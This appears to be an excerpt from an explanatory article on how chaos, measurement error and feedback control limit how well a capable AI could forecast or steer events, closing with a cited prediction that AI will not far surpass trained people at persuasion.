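The research group AI Impacts has argued that chaos limits what even a very capable AI could predict. If any error in a bouncing ball's position grows fivefold at each bounce, for example, an error of 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom, becomes 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. Greater intelligence can't make up for the missing precision, and measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

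Better measurement helps much more when the missing information is large and easy to record, as with the Dutch survey's question about wanting a child. How much a more capable AI could improve forecasts therefore depends on whether the remaining error comes from facts that someone could collect or from tiny differences that nobody can measure in time.

Influencing an outcome can sometimes replace predicting it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects small errors before they grow. Similarly, a machine that could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time. If it could nudge the ball only once, at the start, it would have to predict all the bounces that follow to choose the right nudge.

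Influencing world events usually means persuading people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to reach a limit there too, and predict that it won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Forecasting contests can't test that prediction because they score only entrants' forecasts, not their ability to influence events.
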